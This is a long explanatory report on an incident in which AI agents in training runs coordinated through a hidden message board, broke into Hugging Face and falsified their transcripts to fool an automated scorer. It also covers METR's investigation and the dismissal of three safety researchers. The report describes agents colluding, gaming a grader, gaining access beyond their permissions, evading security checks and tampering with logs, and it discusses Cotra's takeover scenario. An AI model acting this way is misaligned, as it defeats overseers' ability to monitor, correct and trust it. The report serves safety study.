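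The agents gave almost as little thought to deceiving people. They often worked around automated security checks, but their clearest attempts to mislead a person were minor, such as giving a malicious change to Hugging Face's code an innocuous description. Cotra finds this lack of interest in people one of the most comforting features of the incident, but she doubts that it will last.

### Cotra's warning and the replies

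In a personal essay published the week of the report, Cotra wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. The takeover she described would start with agents taking over the AI company itself. She was speaking for herself, not for METR, and "halfway" is an impression rather than a measurement, though she gives specific reasons for it.

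The agents persisted for much longer than in earlier cases. A typical cheat used to involve a single agent spending a few minutes editing the tests meant to check its code, and the most ambitious cases in METR's May report lasted hours. These agents worked for days on projects that continued after individual agents had stopped. They also built up internet access and other resources that might be useful later, often without a specific plan. They helped one another even when this put them at some disadvantage, and the main projects would have made much less progress without that help.

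Cotra expects that within six months, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden group of agents inside an AI company and keep it running undetected. Some readers thought she was predicting a takeover within six months. She added on August 30 that the hidden group would be the start, and that a takeover could follow as the group drew in newer models and the company handed more of its work to AI.

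She told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". The agents were capable enough to do serious damage but made little effort to hide it from people. They tried to fool an automated check because they had read there would be one. She thinks they would probably have tried as hard to fool people if they had read that people would review their transcripts.

Many others shared her alarm. Platformer described astonished messages spreading on social media within hours of publication, and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) called the incident a "canonical event" for the industry. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours subtitled its account, *'Warning shots' for AI*, "we are losing control of AI agents".

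A less dramatic reading is that the agents were only pursuing their task too hard. One reader of Cotra's essay suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong term for a system that uses communication, concealment and influence over its evaluator because they help it finish its work. OpenAI gave a similar explanation, saying the actions stemmed from attempts to complete the tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company also found that its training may have encouraged these actions. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and some were rewarded for it.

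OpenAI doesn't use this to excuse the actions, which it describes as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It too has called the incident a warning shot. One heading in OpenAI's technical report is "Persistence is valuable, but can amplify misalignment".

Much of the evidence fits this reading. Nearly all the major projects ultimately concerned the scorer, and agents declined to make sacrifices that seemed likely to achieve little. The reading explains the volunteers less well, since an agent fixated on its own task shouldn't give it up for others. Patel suggested that training might have rewarded groups of agents jointly, which would make helping the group part of what each agent had learned to pursue. That is plausible, but the investigators could not examine the training. If Patel is right, the agents were no longer pursuing only the tasks OpenAI had given them. According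 to Engadget, OpenAI's list of causes includes agents adopting goals from one another.

Other critics objected to any talk of motives and sacrifice because it treats software as human. Cotra replied with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", which holds that it makes sense to describe a system as having goals if doing so helps predict what it will do. People already talk this way about corporations and ants. She agreed that the agents' motives are in many ways alien. The agents take words such as "sacrifice" from the human writing they were trained on, but training by reward has shaped what they pursue.

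Patel also asked why an agent would care about its score in a test that doesn't affect its training. Cotra answered that a model that tried only during training would be useless to its developer, who would retrain it until it tried in other settings too.

Excessive persistence probably better explains how the incident started, and Cotra's warning is compatible with that explanation because she doesn't claim that the agents bore people ill will. Her warning depends on whether agents like these would hide from people if they expected people to be watching. Researchers could test that by giving HPIM the same impossible tasks and telling it that a person would read its transcript, but OpenAI has restricted access to the model.

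## How far the records can be trusted

METR's findings depend on how complete and accurate its copy of the message board and its transcripts were, and on how well an AI model read them.

### The two datasets

Agents posted on the message board by creating folders in a storage area of Artifactory and putting their text in the folder names. On July 20 OpenAI copied the whole area, about 20 million files and folders. The investigators received the 1.2 million entries whose names began with "zz". Agents probably chose that prefix because their usual tool listed names in reverse alphabetical order, which put messages at the top.

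Wijk and colleagues used text-matching rules to sort the entries with the "zz" prefix. More than a million were pieces of roughly 6,000 files, and about 63,000 were ordinary messages. They could not classify some 80,000 entries this way, which probably include a few hundred more files and a few thousand more messages. Of the entries without the prefix, over 90% seemed to come from agents cheating on hacking tasks, and under 5% looked like normal use of the server.

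OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through Artifactory. The investigators found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully. Agents also exchanged files outside Artifactory, for example through Hugging Face datasets, though scans of the transcripts suggest that this was much less common.

Agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages, and the investigators saw no attempt succeed. However, OpenAI's technical report dates a forged administrator credential for Artifactory to July 13, so agents may have been able to change the board for a week before OpenAI copied it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents probably didn't change it, partly because the agents had little reason to.

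OpenAI attested that the roughly 1,300 transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to contradict this. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators used moments when an agent had seen a clock to estimate when each action happened. To test the method, they hid known times and estimated them from the neighbouring ones. Half of about 139,000 estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. But stretches with many clock readings were overrepresented in the test, and the worst estimate was about nine hours out. The overall order of events is therefore fairly reliable, but a claim that one agent discovered something shortly before another may not be.

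### Tracing a hundred messages

On their third visit, the investigators repeated their tracing test on the fuller set of transcripts, using 100 random messages (not files) posted between July 7 and July 13. For each message, an AI agent searched the transcripts for the action that had written it. It found the action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the probable author, or the author of a script that had posted the message, but not the moment of posting. That leaves one message with no identified author. (The published breakdown of the cases adds up to 101, so one of its figures is probably off by one.)

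Because 99 of the 100 sampled messages led back to agents in the dataset, Wijk and colleagues estimate that these agents produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They estimate that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of the activity, because many transcripts have gaps. Given the usual statistical margin for a sample of 100, the true figures could be as low as about 95% for the agents' share and 86% for the captured share.

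Some transcripts seem to stop early. Three of the sampled messages appeared on the board after the transcripts of the agents that wrote them had ended, in one case about three and a half hours later. Other gaps came from resets, which returned an agent's virtual machine to an earlier state. A reset erased the recent part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it, but not the messages the agent had posted. One agent later reasoned about finding messages it had written but did not remember sending.

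In a separate estimate, the investigators first put the losses from resets at 7.5% of the time the agents ran after finding the board. They later lowered this to 3 or 4% of activity, which fits the tracing result. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the correction, so outsiders cannot check it.

An AI agent did the tracing and could have made mistakes. After the test on the second visit, OpenAI traced six of the 15 messages about Hugging Face, twice as many as the investigators had. Missed matches make a dataset look less complete than it is, so they do not weaken the final estimate.

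Because the test starts from messages on the board, it cannot reveal an agent that joined the attack without posting there. OpenAI also selected the transcripts from ExploitGym runs of two models, and Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out that other models did a small part of the work.

### Transcripts that agents altered

At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts to fool the scorer, and earlier estimates using looser criteria were around 50%. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain results that an agent successfully falsified.

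On July 9 agents could add false text to a command's output. By the morning of July 11 they could make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. The alterations the investigators found were all small, obvious tests. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST".

A transcript is normally good evidence that an agent ran a certain command and that the computer returned a certain output. If an agent can falsify both, readers can trust the transcript only as far as they can spot the changes. The chain of thought was more reliable in these cases, because agents showed no interest in altering it. They wrote openly about what they were trying to do and about their excitement when it worked. Their preparations also remained visible in the transcripts. An altered transcript can therefore still show what an agent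 intended, but readers need a record that the agent could not reach to confirm what happened on the computer.

The count of 96 is a minimum. The search that produced it missed falsified results in the transcript of PHASEONE10841, the agent that had started the board. An earlier search for deception had missed the technique altogether. Very successful tampering might leave nothing to find. Wijk and colleagues consider this unlikely because they would expect to see cases between crude tests and perfect concealment, and they saw none. The timing supports their view, because the most powerful technique appeared only about 17 hours before a large fraction of the agents stopped running, which left little time to use it on anything important.

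Some agents also tried to remove earlier parts of their transcripts, where they had already seen the calculated flag. They edited the log files they could access, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately. The investigators found no case before July 13 in which an agent succeeded.

OpenAI's technical report seems to contradict Wijk and colleagues about the falsified results. It acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their outputs and logs, but says that no observed attempt to manipulate the record of their commands "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues found falsified results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and they guess that an AI scorer would have read the same kind of transcript. OpenAI may mean a different set of logs, but it doesn't say so. This matters because OpenAI's plans for preventing another incident rely heavily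 on monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions. Such a monitor could still have read the agents' candid reasoning, but it could not have trusted the record of every action.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading

The investigators had six days. Reading all 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than thirty years of full-time work, even if each were one million tokens long.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the whole set twelve times, each time for a particular kind of behaviour. The model listed relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Agents running on the same model then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports totalling well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they did not have time to read much of the final analysis of joint projects, team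 structures or the evasion of security checks.

The investigators caught a number of errors. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and they did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When they asked an agent to look for anything interesting, many of its claims did not hold up when checked, though it did find some real conflicts between agents. Wijk and colleagues expect other errors remain. They believe a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of them.

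GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One analysis agent described the disguised change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

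This tendency could distort the findings in opposite directions. The investigators worry that the model's summaries were too charitable about deception, which would make the incident seem less alarming, and that they made the agents' teamwork look more impressive than it was, which would make the incident seem more alarming.

Deliberate deception by the analysis agents was harder to test for. During the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and reading hundreds of transcripts about such cooperation might have made it more likely to collude. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident they would have caught one. Cotra told Axios that they don't believe the model deceived them but can't confirm it.

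Some findings depend on the model more than others. Anyone can read the quoted messages and chains of thought, and Hugging Face has its own records of the break-in. The figure of roughly 700 attackers depends on the model's labels. So does the finding that agents rarely thought about deceiving people, for which charitable labeling is a particular problem. OpenAI also reports little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers, which offers some support, although OpenAI's own models were involved.

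### Hugging Face's and OpenAI's accounts

Hugging Face published its technical timeline on July 27, two days before METR's investigators arrived at OpenAI. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's summary at length. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside sandbox that the agents had taken over as a base. It matched these with its own server logs and reconstructed about 17,600 actions.

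Hugging Face analysed the records with help from a different model, GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). Hugging Face's staff had faced the same difficulty as METR's, and Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes their observation that AI attackers greatly increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

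Hugging Face's records are a valuable check because they did not come through OpenAI. They also helped establish who was responsible. OpenAI had found credentials among the agents' files, and on July 20 it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in and had seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

The accounts agree closely on the main events. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), 7,677 of the reconstructed actions took place on July 11, far more than on any other day. Traffic on the message board peaked that day too. METR's estimated times also match those in OpenAI's technical report:

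| Event | Wijk and colleagues (estimated, UTC) | OpenAI (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | July 10, about 09:40 | July 10, 09:41 |
| Malicious dataset makes a Hugging Face server release private data | July 11, about 04:40 | July 11, 04:38 |
| Agents first run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers | July 11, around 16:00 | July 11, 16:07 |

This agreement is less independent than it looks, because METR's transcripts came from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues also relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details of the attack.

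Hugging Face's and METR's accounts still differ in several ways. Hugging Face describes a single agent, whereas METR counted about 700. Hundreds of agents working through one outside base could easily have looked like a single attacker to Hugging Face.

Hugging Face also inferred that the attacker wanted to steal test solutions, because the only customer content accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, the similar test. But an agent looking for clues about the scorer might have opened the same datasets, so this evidence fits either motive. The chains of thought can be used to distinguish the two, and they suggest that the attacker was looking for clues about the scorer.

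OpenAI's two August documents differ in emphasis. The technical report says that agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The accompanying post adds that many agents already had the correct flag but kept attacking Hugging Face because they were concerned about the grader, OpenAI's word for the scorer.

METR and OpenAI also give different numbers of credentials, and neither explains the difference. Wijk and colleagues write that the agent 38148c found two working credentials on July 10, while OpenAI counts 14.

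OpenAI puts the first write to the rebuilt message board at 16:01 on July 8, but METR's account suggests that this write was not yet a message. In that account, PHASEONE10841 discovered at about that time that it could create folders on the server, then spent about seven hours experimenting and working on its task before it asked other agents for help.

The figures for broken test tasks measure different things. The developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the 898 tasks are impossible, which would be at least 269, while OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198, or 22%. The scorer checked only the flag, so a model could have passed some of the "impossible" tasks by another route. The 198 unsolved tasks still support METR's explanation of how the trouble began, because they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

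OpenAI also writes that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but METR's terms did not allow it to check this claim. For its review of past runs, OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on this incident is weak evidence that it would catch a different one.

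### Before June 26 and after July 13

OpenAI first described the earlier events in detail in its Black Hat talk on August 5. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the sequence from the video of the talk. On May 8 an agent in training was given a task that needed files from the internet, which it could not reach. It tried to break out through Artifactory and failed, but found that it could leave files there. Other agents soon used such files as notes, and by May 26 agents had reached the internet through the Artifactory server.

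The technical report adds that agents were already using other people's Hugging Face credentials without authorisation in May, weeks before the period METR investigated. On May 26 they found six exposed credentials, created a repository on the platform and set up a program there to relay their web requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack.

The earlier period, which METR's records begin too late to cover, also helps to explain the behaviour in July. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" model on June 11, while the old message board was still available. OpenAI's technical report confirms that the research model behind most of the attack had trained while agents had access to the board and the internet. In one training run that contributed to this model, serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing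 data with other agents, rose sharply.

Even within the window, the investigators had only one transcript from before OpenAI replaced the server on July 6. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps related to the incident, yet its technical report describes a security alert on June 27 that responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The responders found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Two days later, agents were running their own commands on the server. OpenAI may have left these events out because the replacement server cut off the access agents had gained. The June 27 alert is critical to judging whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack.

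After July 13 the agents turned back to OpenAI's systems. On July 19 they gained full administrator control of a research cluster and used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys. In a separate run that day, agents from another unreleased model in the same family as Astra found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. They used it to regain administrator access there. METR had identified two other models in the Hugging Face attack.

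The METR and Redwood investigators had no transcripts from the week after July 13. Agents had much greater access to OpenAI's systems by then, and Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out that some agents finally managed to rewrite their earlier transcripts.

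## OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals and the researchers' answers

Investigators of the hack had more than a thousand transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board, but public information about the dismissals is limited to a few short statements from OpenAI, a four-page letter, some posts on X, and press reports, some of which rely on anonymous sources. OpenAI has published no evidence for its accusations. The researchers' answers are much more detailed, but they also rest on the researchers' own word.

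### OpenAI's statements

OpenAI first explained the dismissals on October 1, the day the *Wall Street Journal* broke the news. It gave no examples but said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as Forlini quotes it, and had broken the trust essential to its work.

OpenAI explained the dismissals further on October 8, after the researchers published their letter, by sharing a research leader's internal memo with TechCrunch. The research leader wrote that "these decisions were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's report. The research leader also praised the three researchers' contributions to AI safety and agreed with the recommendations in their letter.

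An OpenAI spokesperson was harsher, telling TechCrunch that an investigation had revealed a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the three had allegedly violated, the circumstances of their dismissal, or how the company protects employees who raise safety concerns.

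On October 9 OpenAI's research leaders replied on X to the researchers' letter. They said of the three researchers that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). They also alleged a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", according to a Daily Caller story reposted by Welborn (2026) in *OpenAI Says Three Fired Safety Researchers Got The Boot*.

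The rest of the post was conciliatory. OpenAI said it was "deeply sad about this outcome" and praised the researchers' "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas", as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). OpenAI also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

OpenAI told Forlini that the three researchers had committed a number of violations that formed a pattern, much as it had told TechCrunch. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

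Over nine days, OpenAI's description grew from mishandled information to a pattern of misconduct and a significant breach of trust, but it never included details. OpenAI accused the three researchers collectively and has not said whether they all did the same thing or whether the "pattern" covers three separate cases. Separate cases seem more likely, because the reasons that Korbak and Wang say they heard have nothing in common.

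OpenAI's claim of a breach beyond what the letter describes is also hard to assess because it could mean two things. The letter covers Korbak's contact with METR, Balesni's work with other companies, the executive's email that Wang opened, a leak to the press and a rumour about a memo. If the claim is accurate, either the three researchers did something else or their letter leaves out damaging facts about one of these matters. OpenAI has not said which, though it could have done so without revealing any confidential information.

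### What the *Wall Street Journal* reported

The more specific accusation, that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, came from the *Journal*'s anonymous sources. OpenAI did not give this reason in its statement of October 1.

OpenAI has come closest to confirming this through the spokesperson, who told TechCrunch that the misconduct went "beyond" sharing information with an evaluator. That wording would normally imply that the sharing was part of the misconduct. But Bot Mutiny gives TechCrunch's paraphrase, not the spokesperson's words, and the spokesperson may simply have been responding to a question about the *Journal*'s story.

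The accusation also fits Wang less well than the other two. Korbak and Balesni both dealt with outsiders as part of their work. Wang's account involves only an executive, the IT department and an inbox, with no outside organisation. Either the *Journal*'s sources extended a claim about two people to all three, or they knew something about Wang that nobody has made public.

Korbak and colleagues write that they did not tell the media about their dismissals and would have preferred to avoid publicity. If so, somebody else told the *Journal*, and it could have been anyone who had heard the news. The researchers object to "the very public manner" of the dismissals, but they do not accuse OpenAI of leaking the story.

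### Korbak's contact with METR

Korbak gave his account in a post on X. At a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, he learned that the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. OpenAI told him, only orally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to ABC News, he received no further details.

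Korbak is right that OpenAI had assigned him the work. But by his account, the company objected to how he communicated, and a technical contact can break the rules while doing his assigned work. METR's terms excluded the agents' training and allowed OpenAI to make redactions. An employee who gave METR uncleared material about training, or described an internal argument over redactions, might well have breached confidentiality. OpenAI has not publicly accused Korbak of either.

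In the letter, the three argue that the investigation was "without precedent" and that OpenAI was still developing its policies as the work went on. They say Korbak "made every effort to act within OpenAI's policies as they then stood" and needed close communication with METR to build trust.

METR's history of the investigation, in which one planned visit became three, supports part of this. Someone at OpenAI must have made many decisions, without precedent, about what to explain to METR.

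This doesn't clear Korbak, because a company can lack a policy on incident investigations and still have an ordinary rule about confidential information, and someone who "made every effort" can still make a mistake. But it does make OpenAI's claim of "clear policies" harder to accept without seeing them. If they were clear, OpenAI could publish the relevant rule and the date it took effect.

OpenAI's silence about METR neither confirms nor contradicts what Korbak says he heard. But the *Journal*'s sources and the spokesperson, rather than Korbak himself, both pointed to contact with an outside organisation. His contact with METR was therefore probably at least part of the reason he was dismissed.

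### Balesni's work with other companies

Balesni's effort to win joint commitments on monitorability required extensive talks with a different group of people outside OpenAI, some of whom presumably work for its competitors.

According to the letter, Balesni discussed the work with board members and top executives and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported it. He also checked in with his managers throughout and "took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them".

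These are substantial claims, and other people could confirm them. If they are true, Balesni was not hiding the project from the company. However, an executive may favour a joint commitment without having seen the document Balesni planned to show another company, or having given him permission to send it. Bot Mutiny's summary, that board members and executives supported him, is slightly stronger than the letter's claim that he worked "with the understanding" that senior people were supportive.

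His removal of sensitive details could also support either side. It shows that he knew the material needed care and that he took some care with it. It also means that he shared material derived from sensitive documents and decided, at least in part, what was safe to leave in. If OpenAI's security staff later disagreed about what was safe, he and they could both be describing the document honestly.

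The letter does not include the reason OpenAI gave Balesni. In a post on X that ABC News quotes, he said he believed OpenAI dismissed the three because they had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

### Wang and the executive's email

Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. She says she opened one of the executive's emails by accident.

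OpenAI had given her access to the executive's account so that she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but they did not. She could not remove the access or log out herself. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own and did not show which account each was meant for. She clicked on a sensitive message by mistake, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access. Bot Mutiny quotes her as writing, "None of this was hidden."

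Wang's account is the easiest of the three to check. Company email systems commonly record who opened which message and when, and IT departments normally keep requests for help. The executive would know whether and when she reported the mistake. OpenAI has all of this evidence and has not publicly disputed any detail of her account.

If she has described everything relevant, dismissing her was a very harsh response to a mistake that she reported herself and that the company's failure made possible. It would discourage other employees from reporting similar mistakes. But OpenAI may have had other grounds. Its spokesperson told TechCrunch that the misconduct concerned "research information", which is an odd description of an executive's email unless the email discussed research.

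Wang then warned her former colleagues that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". But she and Korbak each say they were given a reason. Her complaint makes more sense as an objection to the lack of detail, or as a claim that the stated reason was not the real one. Her own case is also weak evidence that working with outside groups puts people at risk, since it didn't involve any.

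### The leak and the memo

In the letter, the researchers deny two further accusations that OpenAI has not made in its statements to the press.

On September 1, The Information, a technology news site, published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that could make the model harder to monitor. The three researchers write that they were not the source and do not know who was. They also say they had no motive to leak it, because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs. They do not explain how, but perhaps companies speak less freely about unreleased designs after a leak.

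The argument from motive is not very strong, since a researcher worried about a design might also hope that publicity would stop it. The researchers would have drawn suspicion anyway, because Korbak was investigating why Astra models had become harder to monitor and Balesni was discussing monitorability with other companies.

The leak may explain why OpenAI dismissed three people in the same week for such different reasons. A company looking for a leaker would examine messages to outsiders and records of who had opened sensitive files or emails. Such a search could have turned up Korbak's exchanges with METR, Balesni's documents and Wang's access to the executive's account, even if none of them had spoken to The Information. This is conjecture, because OpenAI has not said what prompted its investigation.

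The other accusation is vaguer. The researchers mention rumours about "a shared board-level memo", which they believe rest on a mistaken assumption, but they do not identify the memo or say who was supposed to have shared it. They write that OpenAI never raised the matter with them, so they had no chance to respond. The rumours are just gossip unless the memo played a part in the decision. In that case, OpenAI dismissed people over an accusation it had never put to them, and its investigation would be difficult to call thorough.

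### Replies from METR, staff and the oversight bodies

METR is in the best position outside OpenAI to say what Korbak told it, but the four posts on its list of updates between October 6 and November 5 are about other subjects. Two review parts of an Anthropic risk report, one concerns AI systems that cover up misbehaviour, and one describes weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

METR has good reasons to be careful, since it may owe OpenAI confidentiality and depends on AI companies for access. If it defended Korbak by describing their conversations, it might also reveal the information at issue. Its choice of subjects for these posts is therefore weak evidence of whether he did anything wrong.

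The researchers addressed their letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies. According to CNBC, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, the recipients included OpenAI board members, so some recipients may know whether board members discussed Balesni's work with him. Neither ABC News nor Bot Mutiny quotes a reply from any of the three bodies, and as of October 11, Bot Mutiny had found no report of an outside review of either side's account.

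The clearest responses from staff are the research leaders' memo and post. Forlini also describes a continuing debate inside the company but names no employees who confirm or dispute the letter. An employee who knew that the three had behaved badly would probably be bound by confidentiality, and one who knew that they had not might fear the same treatment. The lack of named witnesses is therefore to be expected whichever side is right.

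The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR, but OpenAI included METR among the four organisations in the pilot it announced on November 16. This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted to punish any contact with METR, though weaker evidence against the idea that the company wanted tighter control over which employees talk to METR and what they tell it.

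### Misconduct or retaliation

In their joint letter, the three researchers defend their conduct and warn that norms at OpenAI are shifting, but they do not directly accuse the company of retaliation. Balesni and Wang come much closer to doing so in their own posts.

NPR reports that the researchers accuse OpenAI of using pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. The evidence for these two motives is quite different.

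The timing is some evidence that OpenAI dismissed the three for supporting pacing. All three had posted on X in September to call for pacing or highlight safety concerns, according to CNBC's report as relayed by Bot Mutiny, and they lost their jobs around the end of the month. But 394 OpenAI employees had signed the open letter calling for pacing, so support for it alone is unlikely to explain the dismissals. The three may still have been singled out because they were more prominent than most signatories and Wang had coined the term, though there is little public evidence of this.

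OpenAI has repeatedly denied the allegations, NPR reports, and says it dismissed the three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. Korbak says he lost his job over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI could accept that and still maintain that he broke its rules and that it was not punishing him for working with outsiders. In his case, the two sides may agree about much of what happened but disagree about whether he was allowed to communicate with METR as he did.

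None of the three researchers denies the basic activity. Korbak talked to METR, Balesni shared edited material with outsiders, and Wang opened the email. OpenAI's concerns probably had some basis, but the company has offered nothing that would let outsiders judge whether they justified dismissal.

The researchers' letter suggests another possibility, that OpenAI changed its standards. They write that if conduct "considered normal last month" is now grounds for dismissal, everyone at the company must guess what is allowed. After the hack and the leak about Astra, OpenAI had obvious reasons to become stricter about information. On September 22 it published formal principles for outside assessments, which suggests that it was replacing improvised arrangements with fixed ones at about the same time. Managers who now thought the rules were clear might have judged July's conduct by September's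 standards. That would have been unfair to the people they dismissed, even if the managers had no wish to silence anyone.

This explanation works fairly well for Korbak and Balesni but less well for Wang, because reading an executive's email without permission was presumably never normal. She does not claim that it was, and says she did it by accident.

Several of the known facts are consistent with all of these explanations. Companies often escort people out immediately when they suspect a breach of confidentiality, whether or not the suspicion is correct. They also tend to say little about dismissals, for legal reasons and to protect privacy. Privacy is a weaker reason here because the three researchers have discussed their cases publicly, but OpenAI may still want to protect the information it says they mishandled. OpenAI's research leaders may have praised the three because they sincerely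 regretted losing colleagues who had broken serious rules, or because they wanted to reassure the remaining safety staff.

Wang wrote that the three "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". In 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, officially for leaking. The blog post *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* covers his account, in which a memo he had written about the company's security played a part in his dismissal. Critics can see a habit of using confidentiality rules against employees who raise awkward subjects, while OpenAI's defenders can see a company that has enforced those rules for years. In both cases the public knows the employees' version far better than the company's.

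The facts that would settle the matter are mostly ordinary office records:

| Undisclosed fact | Would support OpenAI if | Would support the researchers if |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on contact with outsiders over the summer | A written rule already forbade what Korbak and Balesni did | The rule was vague, or OpenAI wrote it afterwards |
| Korbak's messages to METR | He passed on material that OpenAI had refused to release | His managers knew what he was sharing and accepted it |
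| Balesni's documents and his managers' replies | He sent details that his managers had not seen or had told him to remove | His managers saw the documents and did not object |
| Email logs and Wang's requests to IT | She opened several messages, or asked IT to act only after someone noticed | She opened one message, after asking IT to remove her access |
| Start of OpenAI's investigation | A specific security concern prompted it | It began after their public posts, with no specific concern |
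| Treatment of other employees | OpenAI dismissed others for the same conduct | Others did the same and kept their jobs |

The last row may matter most because even a real violation can be a pretext if the company overlooks the same violation by other employees. Only a comparison with how it treated them would reveal that.

OpenAI holds nearly all these records. METR has its side of the correspondence with Korbak, and the companies Balesni dealt with have whatever he sent them. The three researchers have presumably lost access to their work accounts, which would explain why they have published a detailed story but no documents. Even if they had kept copies, publishing internal messages to prove they had handled information properly would invite the same accusation.

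## What Korbak and Balesni said about the company from inside

Two weeks after their letter appeared, Korbak and Balesni gave their first interview since the dismissals, to Kevin Roose and Casey Newton on the news programme *All Things Considered*. Earlier in October, none of the three researchers had responded to NPR's interview requests.

### The October interview

In the second episode of the podcast *Machine Gods*, two of the dismissed researchers tell their side and explain what worries them now that they have left OpenAI, according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026). Kevin Roose, formerly of the *New York Times*, and Casey Newton, who founded Platformer, had just launched the twice-weekly show, which NPR announced in September.

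No transcript of the broadcast or the podcast episode has turned up. The written descriptions include the main claim, that independent safety audits aren't going well, but not the reasons for it. They don't identify the audits Korbak and Balesni had in mind or include anything the two said about OpenAI during METR's investigation.

The letter of October 8 gives some idea of what they may have meant. Korbak and colleagues were worried about what would come next, including that OpenAI would give auditors much less access. They probably weren't complaining about METR's investigation, because they had just listed it, along with OpenAI's other work with auditors that summer, "among our proudest achievements".

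The interview came out six weeks after Altman promised outside assessors wider access, and OpenAI had not yet announced who would get it. The complaint was most likely about that delay. But the headline isn't specific to OpenAI's audits, so the two may have been talking about the whole industry.

### Working with outsiders before the dismissals

Korbak and colleagues write much more about life inside OpenAI in the letter. They describe a company where, until the week they lost their jobs, employees could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and were encouraged to consult independent safety organisations. The description is surprisingly warm, given that they think their employer treated them unfairly. It also helps their defence, because their contact with such organisations is harder to call misconduct if it was normal at the company.

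They claim that OpenAI was still developing its policies during METR's investigation, but also that Korbak upheld norms that had governed the company's work with outsiders "since its early days". These claims are in some tension, because Korbak had a standard to follow if the norms were old and settled, but had to guess if OpenAI was still working out its policies.

Both claims can be true if the norms were informal habits and the policies were formal rules about who could release what. Informal habits may be enough for researchers from several organisations writing a paper together, but they offer much less guidance when outsiders are reading transcripts from an unreleased model and the company is redacting their report.

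Balesni's account of his last call with OpenAI suggests that the limits on talking to outside groups were unclear. In a post that NPR quotes, he wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. An employee can follow a rule against sharing a particular document, but can't know in advance how much talking the company will consider too much.

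If OpenAI used those words, they support the researchers' complaint about shifting standards. But the words come from Balesni's own summary of a call, and OpenAI alleges repeated violations.

### The three recommendations

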